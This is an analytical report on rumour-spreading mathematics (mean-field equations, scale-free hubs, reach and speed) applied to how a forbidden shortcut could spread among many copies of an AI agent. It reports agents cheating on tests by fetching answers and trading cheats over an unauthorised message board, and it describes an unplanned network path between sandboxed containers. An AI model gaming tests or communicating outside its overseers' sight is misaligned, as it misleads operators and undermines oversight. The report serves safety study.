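# What rumour models on even and uneven networks say about the spread of misaligned behaviour among AI agents

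## Rumour models, networks and the question about AI agents

Rumour models describe mathematically how news passes from one person to the next and then dies out. Daley and Kendall introduced the best-known one in a one-page note, *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964), and worked it out in full a year later. Maki and Thompson published a close variant in 1973. In both models, people keep telling a rumour until they meet somebody who already knows it, and then they lose interest. Later researchers put these models on networks and found that when a few members have very many connections, a rumour starts faster but can end up reaching fewer members than it would if everybody had about the same number.

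That result may matter for AI agents, meaning AI models that act with tools and a memory of their own. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model on separate tasks, and one copy, which can write to the others, finds a forbidden shortcut, such as a way to fetch the answers to a test instead of solving it. How many of the thousand will take up the shortcut, and how fast? *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents traded ways of cheating over a message board that nobody had authorised. Such cheating is an example of misaligned behaviour, which is conduct that an agent's developers or users did not want and would forbid.

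Much of the answer depends on why an agent stops passing the shortcut on. Well-connected agents may reduce the final spread if agents stop because the others already know the shortcut, but may increase it if agents stop for reasons that don't depend on what the others know.

### The rules

Each member of the population is in one of three states. An ignorant has not heard the rumour, a spreader is passing it on, and a stifler knows it but no longer passes it on. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader, and a spreader who meets a stifler becomes a stifler. The process ends once no spreaders are left.

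The two models differ only in what happens when two spreaders meet. Both stop under Daley and Kendall's rule, while only the spreader who made the call stops under Maki and Thompson's. Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos (2025) report in *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* that Maki and Thompson did not cite Daley and Kendall's earlier work, and that they also proposed a version in which both spreaders stop.

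On average, the difference between the two models matters little, as an example with six ignorants, three spreaders and one stifler shows. If every pair in Daley and Kendall's model meets at a rate of once an hour, the eighteen pairs of an ignorant and a spreader produce new spreaders at a rate of 18 an hour. The three pairs of a spreader and the stifler remove 3 spreaders an hour, and the three pairs of spreaders remove 6, because each meeting removes two. If every spreader in Maki and Thompson's model calls every other member at a rate of once an hour, new spreaders again appear at a rate of 18 an hour. Calls to the stifler remove 3 spreaders an hour, and the six calls that spreaders make to one another remove 6, because each call removes one. Both models remove 9 spreaders an hour in total, because two spreaders call each other twice as often as they would meet, but each call removes half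 as many. In *Rumours with general initial conditions*, Belen and Pearce (2004) therefore derive one set of average equations for both models when the population is very large.

Daley and Kendall also considered looser rules. A spreader might tell the rumour only with some probability, or might need several frustrating meetings before giving up. The version that most later work on networks uses comes from Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2007), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, who follow Maki and Thompson in having the caller stop and attach a rate to each event:

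- The spreading rate λ is the rate at which a contact between a spreader and an ignorant turns the ignorant into a spreader.
- The stifling rate α is the rate at which a spreader stops when it contacts somebody who already knows.
- The forgetting rate δ is the rate at which a spreader stops by itself, with no contact at all.

An agent follows the second rule if it stops posting a shortcut because the board is already full of posts about it, and the third if it keeps posting until its task ends, regardless of what other agents know.

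### How a rumour differs from an epidemic

The standard epidemic model, SIR, also has three states: susceptible, infected and recovered. Infection spreads like a rumour, through contact between someone who has the disease and someone who does not. Recovery works differently. In SIR, as Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015) explain in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, infected people recover after a certain time regardless of whom they meet.

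If three of the ten members from before are infected and each recovers after an hour on average, recoveries come at a rate of 3 an hour, both early and late in the outbreak. If the three are spreading a rumour instead, the rate at which they stop is almost zero at the start and rises as more members hear it. When the other seven are ignorants, the three spreaders stop at a rate of 6 an hour, entirely through meetings among themselves. When the others are one ignorant and six stiflers, the rate is 24 an hour, because the spreaders also meet stiflers.

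This changes what happens to the seed, the first spreader. An infected person may recover before infecting anyone, and a disease takes off only if its reproduction number is above one. That number is the average number of others that one affected member affects in a population that is still clean. A rumour's seed cannot stop before it has told someone, because nobody else knows the rumour yet. Even then, in a population of a thousand, the chance that the next call goes from one of the two spreaders to the other is only 1 in 999. In the average equations, the rumour gets going however small the initial group of spreaders is. Ducasse (2026) calls this a "hair-trigger effect" in *Propagation of opinions on a network*.

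Forgetting removes that guarantee. The model of Nekovee and colleagues reduces to Maki and Thompson's rumour model when δ is zero and to the SIR epidemic model when α is zero, so changing these two rates moves it between the two. Daley and Kendall warned in their first note that results for rumours need not match what the analogy with epidemics suggests, and that rumour models can be built in several ways depending on the mechanism assumed. The warning applies with more force to AI agents, because nobody has yet established how misaligned behaviour spreads among them.

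### Even and uneven networks

In the original models, anyone can meet anyone. In most real populations, members can reach only some of the others, and a network records who can reach whom as links between members. A member's degree, written k, is the number of other members it is linked to.

In an evenly connected network, which the literature calls homogeneous, nearly all members have a degree close to the average. For example, if ten members are arranged in a circle and each is linked to its neighbour on either side, there are ten links and every member has degree 2. A large network whose links are placed purely at random also counts as evenly connected, since very few members have a degree far from the average.

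The growth rule that Barabási and Albert proposed in 1999 can produce an uneven network of the same size. The network starts with three members, A, B and C, all linked to one another. Seven newcomers then join one at a time. Each makes a single link, choosing a partner with a probability proportional to the number of links the partner already has. The first newcomer, D, is equally likely to pick A, B or C. If it picks A, then A holds three of the eight link ends, and the next newcomer picks A with probability 3/8. Members that gain links early therefore tend to gain more. In one ordinary outcome, A finishes with seven links, B with three, C and D with two each, and the remaining six members with one each. The network again has ten links and an average degree of 2, like the circle, but A is now a hub, a member with far more links than the average.

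Such a network becomes scale-free as it grows large. Its degrees follow a power law, meaning that the share of members with k links is proportional to 1/k^γ, where γ is a fixed exponent. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues put this exponent between 2 and 3 for many real networks. Under the growth rule it is 3, so members with twice as many links are eight times rarer. A network of ten members is too small to show this pattern, so suppose a thousand copies of a model have six links each on average. If the links were placed at random, the odds that even one copy had twenty or more would be about 1 in 200. Under the growth rule, nearly thirty copies would have that many, and the largest hub would have around a hundred.

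### From people to agents

For AI agents the terms translate roughly as follows.

| Rumour model | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | An agent that has read nothing about the shortcut |
| Spreader | An agent that has the shortcut in its context or memory and writes it where others will read it |
| Stifler | An agent that has the shortcut but no longer writes about it |
| Link | A channel by which one agent's output can reach another: a direct message, a common folder, a shared board |
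| Contact | An occasion on which the other agent actually reads that output |
| Seed | The first agent with the shortcut |

An agent's context is the text the underlying model can see at a given moment, and a shared board is any file store, wiki or message page that many agents can read and write. The shortcut sits in text and doesn't change the model's trained weights, so two copies of one model can be in different states at the same time. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, bases its epidemic model of agents on this point and treats the running session as the unit that gets infected. In that model a reset can make a session clean again, whereas nobody in Daley and Kendall's model can return to not having heard the rumour.

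Links and contacts are easy to confuse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a link by what has already happened, drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the second reuses the first one's output. Wu and colleagues start from what could happen. They used the software in which a common coding agent runs its commands to start two separate containers (enclosures meant to keep programs apart), and found that text could pass from one to the other over a default network. This unplanned link becomes a contact only if an agent finds the path and reads what is there, and no agent took part in the test.

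The table also does not show a difference in what the teller learns. Two people in conversation both find out whether the news was new. An agent that leaves a note in a folder may never find out who read it or whether the reader already knew what it said, and the stifling rule cannot apply without that knowledge.

Rumour models were made to describe people. Daley and Gani's textbook *Epidemic Modelling* (1999) traces the original motive to a possible likeness between physical and psychological infections. In the models, people stop spreading a rumour because it is worth telling only while it is news to the listener. AI agents may not share this preference for novelty. An agent might repeat a stale message indefinitely, or stop after a single post because its instructions call for only one. Applying these models to AI agents is therefore an analogy, and we need evidence from experiments and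 incidents to tell how far it holds.

### Hearing, adopting and passing on

In the rumour model, an ignorant hears the rumour, accepts it and starts to repeat it in a single contact. Nekovee and colleagues describe the final result as the fraction that ever hears the rumour, while Ducasse describes the corresponding fraction as those who have adopted the opinion. The difference hardly matters for gossip, but it matters a great deal for a forbidden shortcut, because an agent that reads about a cheat and ignores it has done no harm.

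An agent hears of the shortcut when a description of it enters the agent's context, adopts the shortcut by acting on it, and passes it on by putting it where other agents will read it. Each step can happen without the next. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) find that agents' uptake of a claim depends on how many peers endorse it, so hearing it once may not be enough. Adoption can also stall after a first success. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted self-promoting ideas in small teams of coding agents and counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file contained text clearly arguing for the idea. When the first carrier could message just one teammate, the idea often failed to spread beyond that teammate.

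Agents also need not adopt a behaviour before passing it on. An agent that summarises a message board for its colleagues may copy the shortcut into the summary without ever using it, so a count of cheating agents would miss that agent.

An invented example shows how merging the three can distort a forecast. Suppose each agent that passes on the shortcut has five readers, half of the readers adopt it, and one in five adopters writes about it, with nobody else passing it on. Each source then produces 5 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.5 new sources, and the spread dies out. Somebody who measured only adoption and assumed that every adopter becomes a spreader would get 2.5 and predict an outbreak. The epidemic model of Wu and colleagues treats exposure carefully but is open to a similar mistake, because it counts a session as infected if it either carries out the harmful action or writes it down, and a session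 that carries out the action without writing it down infects nobody. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure onward transmission.

### Reach and speed

The final reach, r, is the fraction of the population that has heard the rumour when no spreaders are left. Speed is how quickly the number of members who have heard it grows, especially at the start. Ducasse treats "how much" and "how fast" as separate questions, as do Nekovee and colleagues, but less precise descriptions don't distinguish them. Cui and O'Hare (2026) write in *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks* that rumours "spread more efficiently" on scale-free networks, which could mean that they spread faster or reach more members. Later in the article, they say that hubs can speed up the start and still limit the final reach.

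Suppose that on one network 300 of the thousand copies have heard of the shortcut after an hour, and the rumour dies out at 600. On another network only 50 have heard after an hour, but 800 eventually do. An operator who notices the trouble within the hour and shuts the system down is better off with the second network, but the first is safer if nobody is watching.

The same trade-off applies when people want news to spread. In *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, Moreno, Nekovee and Pacheco (2004) considered uses such as keeping copies of a database up to date. They suggest that starting from the hubs and stopping the process once it has reached enough members is more efficient than starting at random and letting it die out by itself.

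## Theory for evenly connected networks: about four fifths hear the rumour

When nearly all members have the same number of links, a simple theory uses only the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, not who is linked to whom. It predicts that about 80% of the population hears the rumour if spreaders stop only through stifling and stifling is as likely as spreading. The theory works well when anyone can reach almost anyone, but it can fail completely when members have few links.

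### The three equations

Let i, s and r(t) be the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers at time t, and let k be the average degree. The mean-field equations in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* are:

- di/dt = −λk · i · s
- ds/dt = λk · i · s − αk · s · (s + r(t))
- dr/dt = αk · s · (s + r(t))

Each spreader has k links on average. A share i of them leads to ignorants, who become spreaders at rate λ. The remaining share, s + r(t), leads to members who already know the rumour, and those contacts stop the spreader at rate α.

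Suppose a thousand copies of a model have six links each, and λ and α are both 1 an hour. When there are 600 ignorants, 290 spreaders and 110 stiflers, new spreaders appear at a rate of 1000 × 6 × 0.6 × 0.29 = 1,044 an hour, and spreaders stop at a rate of 1000 × 6 × 0.29 × 0.4 = 696 an hour. The number of spreaders grows until half the copies have heard the rumour, at which point spreaders make up about 31% of the population.

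Nekovee and colleagues later derived these equations from a model of individual members on a network. Their derivation relies on one approximation, that the chance an ignorant's neighbour is a spreader equals the share of spreaders in the population. This is inexact on a real network, where members who know the rumour tend to be neighbours because they heard it from each other.

### Deriving the final reach

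Let A be k times the integral of s over the whole course of the rumour. This is the total number of contacts spreaders make, divided by the population size.

1. The first equation gives i(t) = i(0) · exp(−λk∫s dt). Nearly everyone starts as an ignorant, so i(0) is about 1. At the end i is 1 − r, where r is the final reach, and therefore 1 − r = exp(−λA).
2. Let B be the part of A that spreaders spend on ignorants, which is k times the integral of i · s. By the first equation, the total fall in i is λB. That fall is r, so B = r/λ.
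3. Contacts with members who already know make up the rest, A − B. By the third equation they produce all the stiflers, so r = α(A − B).
4. Putting r/λ for B gives A = r/α + r/λ, and so λA = (1 + λ/α) r.

Step 1 then becomes

r = 1 − exp(−(1 + λ/α) r).

The share of the network that hears the rumour does not depend on the average degree. Extra links speed up spreading and stifling equally, so they only change how soon the rumour ends.

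Counting calls gives the same answer when every call to an ignorant succeeds and every call to someone who knows stops the caller. Everyone who hears the rumour makes one wasted call, which stops them, and everyone except the seed receives one successful call. So if R members hear the rumour, they make 2R − 1 calls in total. If those calls go to members at random, the chance that a given member receives none is about exp(−2r), where r is the share of members who hear the rumour. This chance must equal 1 − r, the share who never hear it.

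### Why there is no threshold

Zero always solves the equation for r, and there is a second solution for every positive λ. Plotted against r, the right-hand side is a curve that starts at zero with slope 1 + λ/α, bends steadily downwards and is still below 1 when r = 1. The left-hand side is a straight line from zero with slope 1. When λ is positive, the curve starts out steeper than the line, so it rises above the line and must cross it again before r = 1.

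For an SIR epidemic, the same steps give r = 1 − exp(−(λk/δ) r), where δ is the recovery rate. The slope of the right-hand side at r = 0 is λk/δ, the reproduction number, and when it is below 1 the only solution is r = 0. Nekovee and colleagues attribute the rumour model's lack of such a threshold to the start of the process, when stifling, unlike recovery, is still negligible. The rumour model does have a threshold if spreaders can also forget the rumour.

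Even without a threshold, a rumour may reach only a small part of the population. If λ is a tenth of α, about 18% of the population hears the rumour, and if λ is a hundredth of α, only 2% does.

### Solutions and simulations

With λ = α, the equation becomes r = 1 − exp(−2r), which has the solution r = 0.797. The table gives further solutions for λ = 1 next to simulation results from *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*. The simulations used networks of 10,000 nodes with an average degree of 6.

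| α | Final reach, equation | Final reach, simulation | Never hear, out of 1,000 (equation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.962 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | fewer than 1 |

The simulated and predicted reach never differ by more than about two percentage points. At α = 0.1, though, 2 members in a thousand never hear the rumour in the simulation, while the equation predicts 1 in 60,000. Members with only three links, the fewest in these networks, probably account for much of that gap, since they are less likely to hear the rumour than the average member.

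When λ = 1, a spreader with α = 0.1 makes ten wasted contacts on average before it stops. Duan and Ganesh (2021) proved in *The proportion of the population never hearing a rumour* that the share of a well-mixed population that never hears the rumour depends only on this average. The share is the same whether every member stops after exactly ten wasted contacts or half stop after five and half after fifteen. It falls roughly exponentially as the average rises.

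How many AI agents hear of a shortcut depends heavily on how soon they stop posting it once they find that others already have it. If every copy stops the first time it finds a reader who already has the shortcut, about a fifth of the copies never hear of it. If every copy keeps posting through ten such discoveries, nearly all of them hear of it.

### The baseline for a thousand copies

Mean-field equations describe averages, and an average of 797 could come from some runs that reach everyone and others that reach hardly anyone. Sudbury ruled this out for the Maki–Thompson model in 1985 by proving that, as the population grows, the fraction that never hears the rumour converges in probability to about 0.203, even with a single seed. Ben-Ari and colleagues note that this corrected the value Maki and Thompson first gave. Some papers still quote 0.238, which Belen and Pearce attribute to a typographical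 error.

So about 203 of a thousand copies never hear of the shortcut. Watson later showed that this number varies from run to run according to a bell curve. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model*, give a variance that implies a standard deviation of about 17 copies, so 19 runs out of 20 should leave between roughly 170 and 236 copies uninformed.

The rumour very rarely dies out early. Wang and Yang give the probability that only one other member ever hears it as exactly 1/n², where n is the number of ignorants at the start. For 999 ignorants that is about one in a million, because each of the first two spreaders must next call the other, who already knows the rumour, and the chance of that is 1 in 999 for each.

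Duan and Ganesh use the birthday paradox, that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday, to explain why a single seed is enough. The order in which spreaders make their calls doesn't affect the final count, so we can let the seed make its calls first. In a population of a thousand, a seed calling at random tells about forty others before it reaches someone it has already told. These forty new spreaders each have plenty of ignorants to call, so it is very unlikely that all of them will fail to pass the rumour on.

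The baseline for the rest of the report is a network of a thousand copies in which every copy can reach every other and each stops spreading the rumour at the first duplicate. A shared board that every copy reads at random comes close to meeting the first two conditions. Whether agents stop at duplicates is an empirical question.

### How fast the rumour spreads

At the start, almost nobody has heard the rumour (i is nearly 1), so the stifling term is negligible. The second equation reduces to ds/dt = λk · s, and the share of spreaders grows as exp(λkt). The early growth rate is λ times the average degree and doesn't depend on α.

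With six links per copy and λ = 1 an hour, the number of spreaders doubles about every seven minutes. The rumour takes about ln N/(λk) to spread from one copy in N to a substantial share of them, which is 69 minutes for a thousand copies. Solving the full equations with α = 1 shows that half the copies have heard the rumour after 75 minutes and three quarters after about 106.

The time grows with the logarithm of the population, so a million copies would need only 69 minutes more than a thousand to reach the same shares. Doubling the number of links would halve all these times.

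The same pattern appears in a simpler process, in which everyone who knows a rumour calls one random member each round and nobody ever stops. Doerr's *Rumor Spreading* cites a 1985 proof by Frieze and Grimmett that the rumour reaches all n members after about log₂ n + ln n rounds, or about 17 rounds for a thousand members and 34 for a million.

### When members have few links

A new spreader always has at least one neighbour who already knows the rumour, the one who passed it on. The theory above ignores this and assumes that the spreader's neighbours are no more likely to know the rumour than anyone else. The error hardly matters when the spreader has hundreds of links, but it greatly changes the result when the spreader has only two.

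Suppose the thousand copies form a ring, and each can write only to the copy on either side. The seed is sure to tell one neighbour. The rumour then has two ends, and the spreader at each end is as likely to contact the copy behind it, which knows the rumour, as the one ahead, which doesn't. Each end therefore advances by an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one copy. Including the two copies that already knew, the rumour reaches four copies on average, while the mean-field equation predicts 797.

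More links help a rumour spread, as long as they lead to new parts of the network. Junior, Rodriguez and Speroto (2020), in *The Maki-Thompson rumor model on infinite Cayley trees*, studied networks without loops in which every member has the same number of links. With three links, a new spreader has two ignorant neighbours and one who knows, so its first contact succeeds with probability 2/3. If it does, only one of the three neighbours is still ignorant, and the next contact succeeds with probability 1/3. On average, the spreader recruits 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9 members. This reproduction number is below 1, so the rumour always dies out, after reaching 18 members on average.

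With four links, the reproduction number is about 1.22, and the rumour spreads without end with probability 0.66. That probability rises to 0.93 with six links and above 0.999 with fifty-one. Spreaders who persist longer can make up for having fewer links. If they stop only after their second wasted contact, the probability is 0.94 even with three links.

In many real networks, a member's neighbours also know one another. A small-world network has such clusters plus a few shortcuts between distant members. *Criticality of rumor propagation on small-world networks* (Zanette, 2001) simulated rumours on these networks. The simulations started with a ring in which every member had links to its four nearest neighbours, then redirected each link to a random member with probability p. Below p ≈ 0.19, the rumour died close to its origin, and the number who heard it did not grow with the population.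 Above that value, it could reach a fixed share of the population.

In *Dynamics of rumor propagation on small-world networks*, Zanette followed single runs among 100,000 members. One run at p = 0.05 reached 32 members and one at p = 0.3 reached 22,258, although the average number of links was the same. Only about 35% of runs took off at p = 0.3. At p = 1, where the network is fully random, about 70% did, close to the 66% that Junior and colleagues calculated for trees with four links per member. So even without clusters, a rumour on a network this sparse fails to take off about a third of the time.

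Zanette's earlier simulations also give reason for caution about the good agreement in the table above. On his fully random networks, the average reach stayed below 0.797 and approached it only as the number of links grew, whereas the simulation with six links and α = 1 gave a value slightly above 0.797. The two sets of simulations may differ in how a spreader goes through its neighbours, a detail the mean-field equations leave out.

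Agliari, Pachon and colleagues (2017), in *Phase transition for the Maki-Thompson rumour model on a small-world network*, proved that this kind of transition exists on a similar network, a ring with extra random links. With few enough extra links, the number who hear the rumour is almost certainly no more than the logarithm of the population, which is about seven for a thousand members. In their simulations of a simple ring, the rumour stayed local up to an average of about 0.6 extra links per member and reached a fixed share of the population once the average was about 1.4 or more. Their mean-field formula has no such transition. At 0.5 extra links per member, it gives about 66% of the population hearing the rumour, but in the simulations the rumour stays near its origin however large the population is.

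The lack of a threshold therefore comes from averaging over a well-mixed population. *Extinction, Survival and Fluctuations for the Spatial Maki–Thompson Model on Infinite Graphs* (de Araújo, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a rumour with a limited number of seeds is certain to die out on an infinite network. If nobody has more than six links, the condition holds whenever λ is below about 0.36α. At λ = 0.3α, the mean-field equation still predicts that 42% of the population hears the rumour. On line-like networks, such as a chain or a ladder, de Araújo and colleagues prove that the rumour dies out for all positive λ and α.

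They also point out that adding spreaders doesn't always make a rumour reach more members, because a spreader can stop its neighbours from passing the rumour on as well as inform them. In an SIR epidemic, by contrast, an extra infected member never reduces the final number of cases.

In *The Maki–Thompson Model with Spontaneous Stifling on Symmetric Networks*, Garcia, Luiz and Machado (2025) study networks whose members fall into a few types, with all members of a type in structurally identical positions. They prove that the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers follow mean-field equations as the population size n grows, with normally distributed fluctuations of order 1/√n. For a thousand copies, this random variation is a few percentage points at most, in line with Watson's result for the well-mixed case.

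The theorem is informative only if a fixed share of the population starts out as spreaders. With a single seed, that share tends to zero as the population grows, and so does everything the equations predict. The predictions can also be wrong on sparse networks, such as the simple ring that Garcia and colleagues include among their examples. If 1% of a ring's members start as spreaders, the limiting equations without forgetting predict a final reach of about 80%. By the count above, each seed accounts for about four members, so the true figure is at most 4%. The discrepancy arises because a step in the proof replaces the state of a member's actual neighbours with the average for their type, the same approximation that Nekovee and colleagues made.

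## Theory and simulation for networks with hubs: a faster start and a smaller reach

The equations for evenly connected networks use one average degree for every member. If a few members have a hundred links and most have three or four, that average describes hardly anyone, so theorists write separate equations for each degree. When rumours end only through stifling, these equations predict that a rumour starts faster on a scale-free network than on an even one with the same number of links, but that fewer members eventually hear it, about 59% instead of 80% when stifling is as likely as spreading.

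### The equations by degree

Let P(k) be the share of members with k links and E[k] the average degree. Among the members with k links, let i_k, s_k and r_k be the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers. Two more quantities connect the classes:

- S = Σ k · P(k) · s_k / E[k], the chance that a random link leads to a spreader
- W = Σ k · P(k) · (s_k + r_k) / E[k], the chance that a random link leads to someone who already knows the rumour

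The equations in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* are then:

- di_k/dt = −λk · i_k · S
- ds_k/dt = λk · i_k · S − αk · s_k · W
- dr_k/dt = αk · s_k · W

An ignorant member with k links can hear the rumour through any of them. Each link leads to a spreader with probability S, so the member becomes a spreader at rate λk · S. A spreader with k links calls along all of them. Each link leads to someone who already knows the rumour with probability W, so the spreader stops at rate αk · W. Members with many links therefore hear the rumour sooner and stop spreading it sooner.

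S and W include the factor k because well-connected members sit at the end of more links. In the earlier network of ten members, A has seven of the twenty link ends, so a random link end belongs to A 35% of the time, although A is only a tenth of the population.

Nekovee and colleagues use a more general form that lets hubs be more likely to have other hubs as neighbours. Both groups of researchers drew a long list of degrees and used it to solve the equations on a computer, without an actual network. Their results therefore leave out anything that depends on exactly who is linked to whom.

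### How much faster the rumour starts

At the start nearly everybody is an ignorant, so i_k is close to 1, W is close to 0, and the second equation becomes ds_k/dt = λk · S. Multiply both sides by k · P(k)/E[k] and add up over all degrees. The left side becomes dS/dt and the right side becomes λ · (E[k²]/E[k]) · S, where E[k²] is the average of the squared degrees. The rumour therefore grows exponentially at the rate

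λ · E[k²]/E[k].

If everyone has the same degree, this is λ times that degree, as before. On an uneven network it is higher, because a hub's links both make it hear early and let it tell many others. In the network of ten, the squared degrees add up to 72 and the degrees to 20, so their ratio is 3.6. For the circle, which has the same number of links, the ratio is 2.

On a scale-free network the ratio also depends on the size of the population, since a larger population has larger hubs. With an exponent of 3, the average degree is about twice the smallest degree, m, so an average of 7 means m is 3.5. The largest hub among N members has around m√N links. (*Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* reports a largest hub of about 280 links for 10,000 members with m = 3, close to the 300 this formula gives.) With that as the largest degree, E[k²] is about m² · ln N, and E[k²]/E[k] is about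 (m/2) · ln N, or 1.75 · ln N.

| Network with average degree 7 | Largest degree | E[k²]/E[k] | Early doubling time if λ is 1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | around 20 | 8 | 5.2 minutes |
| Scale-free, 1,000 members | around 110 | 12.1 | 3.4 minutes |
| Scale-free, 1,000,000 members | around 3,500 | 24.2 | 1.7 minutes |

So hubs make early growth about 1.5 times as fast in a fleet of a thousand copies and three times as fast in a fleet of a million. These figures come from the formula, and nobody has measured them on agents. They also assume that a hub with a hundred links makes a hundred times as many calls as a member with one link.

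The scale-free network's advantage shrinks as the rumour spreads. Nekovee and colleagues solved the equations for a million members with an average degree of 7, assuming that spreaders stopped only by forgetting. The rumour took nearly twice as long to reach half the population on a random graph as on a scale-free network. The threefold advantage in early growth had thus shrunk to about twofold by the halfway point, presumably because the hubs had all heard the rumour and it still had to reach the members with few links.

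On a real network with stifling, the early advantage is probably smaller too, because each neighbour a hub tells is one more who can stifle it, an effect the mean-field equations miss. Suppose λ = α and a hub with 100 links has just heard the rumour from one neighbour, while the other 99 are still ignorant. If it calls its neighbours at random, it tells about 11 of them on average before it reaches one who has already heard. By the same calculation, a member with six links tells about 1.8. The hub has 17 times as many links but recruits only about six times as many spreaders.

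### How many fewer members hear it

The final reach follows from the same count of contacts as on an even network. Spreaders still make r/λ + r/α contacts per member over the life of the rumour, since that count did not depend on anyone's degree. What changes is who receives them. A member with k links gets k/E[k] times the average number, and so never hears the rumour with probability exp(−(1 + λ/α) · r · k/E[k]). Averaging over all degrees gives

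r = 1 − Σ P(k) · exp(−(1 + λ/α) · r · k/E[k]).

If everyone has the same degree, this equation reduces to the one that gave 0.797. If degrees differ, the reach is always smaller, whatever the values of λ and α. This is because a member's chance of missing the rumour falls exponentially with its degree, steeply at first and then more slowly. Moving contacts from a poorly connected member to a hub therefore makes that member much more likely to miss the rumour but barely changes the hub's chance, since the hub would have heard it anyway.

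The table compares the even-network equation with the scale-free results in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, for 10,000 members with an average degree of 6, an exponent of 3 and λ = 1.

| α | Final reach, even network | Final reach, scale-free network | Extra members who never hear, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.592 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.818 | 122 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.962 | 35 |
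| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.988 | 12 |

With the degrees that Barabási and Albert's growth rule produces, the formula above gives 0.59 for α = 1 and 0.82 for α = 0.5, consistent with the table. For α = 0.1 it gives 0.998, which would make the last gap even smaller.

At α = 1, a thousand members make about 1,184 calls, an average of two for each of the 592 who hear the rumour. A member with three links receives 0.6 of these calls on average, and one with sixty links receives 12, though only the first tells it anything new. About 55% of the members with three links never hear the rumour, compared with 31% of those with six and 2% of those with twenty. Under the growth rule, 60% of members have only three or four links, so most of the members who never hear the rumour are in this group.

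Members who never hear the rumour make no calls, so still more members miss it. If the thousand members of a network with hubs made 1,594 calls, as many as on an even network, 311 of them would miss the rumour, compared with 203 on the even network. But they make fewer calls than that, and the number who miss it settles at 408.

When stifling is weak, the gap nearly closes because spreaders make many more calls. At α = 0.1, they make about eleven calls per member. Hubs receive far more than an equal share of these, but even a member with three links can expect five or six. An operator can therefore rely on hubs to limit the spread of a forbidden shortcut only if agents quickly stop spreading it when they find that others already have it.

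### The two roles of hubs

Hubs hear the rumour early because many links lead to them, and they pass it on quickly. Soon many of their calls go to neighbours who already know it, so the hubs stop spreading it. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, this reduces the rumour's reach because hubs that have stopped no longer pass it to the many neighbours who have yet to hear it. Those neighbours often have few other links, and some of those links lead to other hubs that have also stopped.

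Nekovee and colleagues call these the "conflicting roles" of hubs. They compared a random graph with a scale-free network, again for a million members with an average degree of 7, with λ = α = 1 and no forgetting. The rumour grew faster at first on the scale-free network but reached more members on the random graph. The formula above gives a final reach of about 73% for the random graph and, if the smallest degree is four, 64% for the scale-free network. The random graph falls short of the 80% reached on a perfectly even network because its degrees also vary somewhat. Much of the 20-point gap in the earlier table therefore comes from using a perfectly even network as the comparison. The gap between a scale-free network and a random graph is about half as large.

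Both groups solved equations that use the mean-field approximation, so their agreement is weak evidence about real networks. Direct simulations of Maki and Thompson's model on scale-free networks are better evidence. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that these also show a smaller reach and agree well with the equations.

### When hubs increase the reach

The comparison assumes that the rumour would spread widely on the even network. On a sparse network, or with a low spreading rate, it may die out near its origin, and in that case hubs can help it spread.

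Suppose a fleet has one coordinating copy that exchanges messages with 999 workers, who cannot message one another. If λ = α and the coordinator starts the rumour and calls workers at random, it tells about 39 of them before it calls one who already knows. Those workers can call only the coordinator, so they don't spread the rumour any further. About 40 of the thousand copies hear it, all within a few minutes if λ is 1 an hour, compared with 797 if every copy could reach every other. But the fleet has only 999 links, and a rumour on a ring with almost the same number reaches four copies on average. The hub therefore increases the reach tenfold compared with an equally sparse even network.

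A low spreading rate has a similar effect. If λ is a tenth of α, a new spreader with ten links and one neighbour who already knows the rumour tells 0.64 others on average, so a rumour among such members dies out. Under the same conditions, a hub with a hundred links tells about 3.3 others and can keep the rumour going.

Simulations support the first half of this argument. In *From subcritical behavior to elusive transitions in rumor models* (2021), Ferraz de Arruda, Jeub and colleagues ran Maki and Thompson's model on random networks in which every member has ten links. For small λ, the share of members who heard the rumour was smaller in larger networks, which is further evidence of a threshold on even networks. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) treats this threshold as established.

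For power-law networks, they studied a variant in which stiflers forget the rumour and become ignorants again. The threshold seemed to vanish in large networks with exponents of 2.25 and 2.75, but not in those with an exponent of 3.5. Very large hubs therefore appear to keep even weak rumours alive. This is only indirect evidence about the original model, in which nobody becomes ignorant again, and the exponent of 3 used in most of the calculations above lies exactly on the boundary between networks where the threshold vanishes and those where it doesn't.

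Hubs therefore reduce the reach of a rumour that would spread widely without them, but they can also let a rumour spread that would otherwise die out. To tell which case applies, an AI developer needs to know whether some agents are hubs, how many channels each agent reads, and how readily agents take up what they find there.

### Why it hardly matters who starts the rumour

In *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, starting a rumour at a hub did not increase its final reach. Seeds with 3, 6, 20 and about 280 links all led to the same final reach, both at α = 1 and at α = 0.1. Only the speed differed, and partway through, the share of members who had heard the rumour could differ by as much as 30% between seeds.

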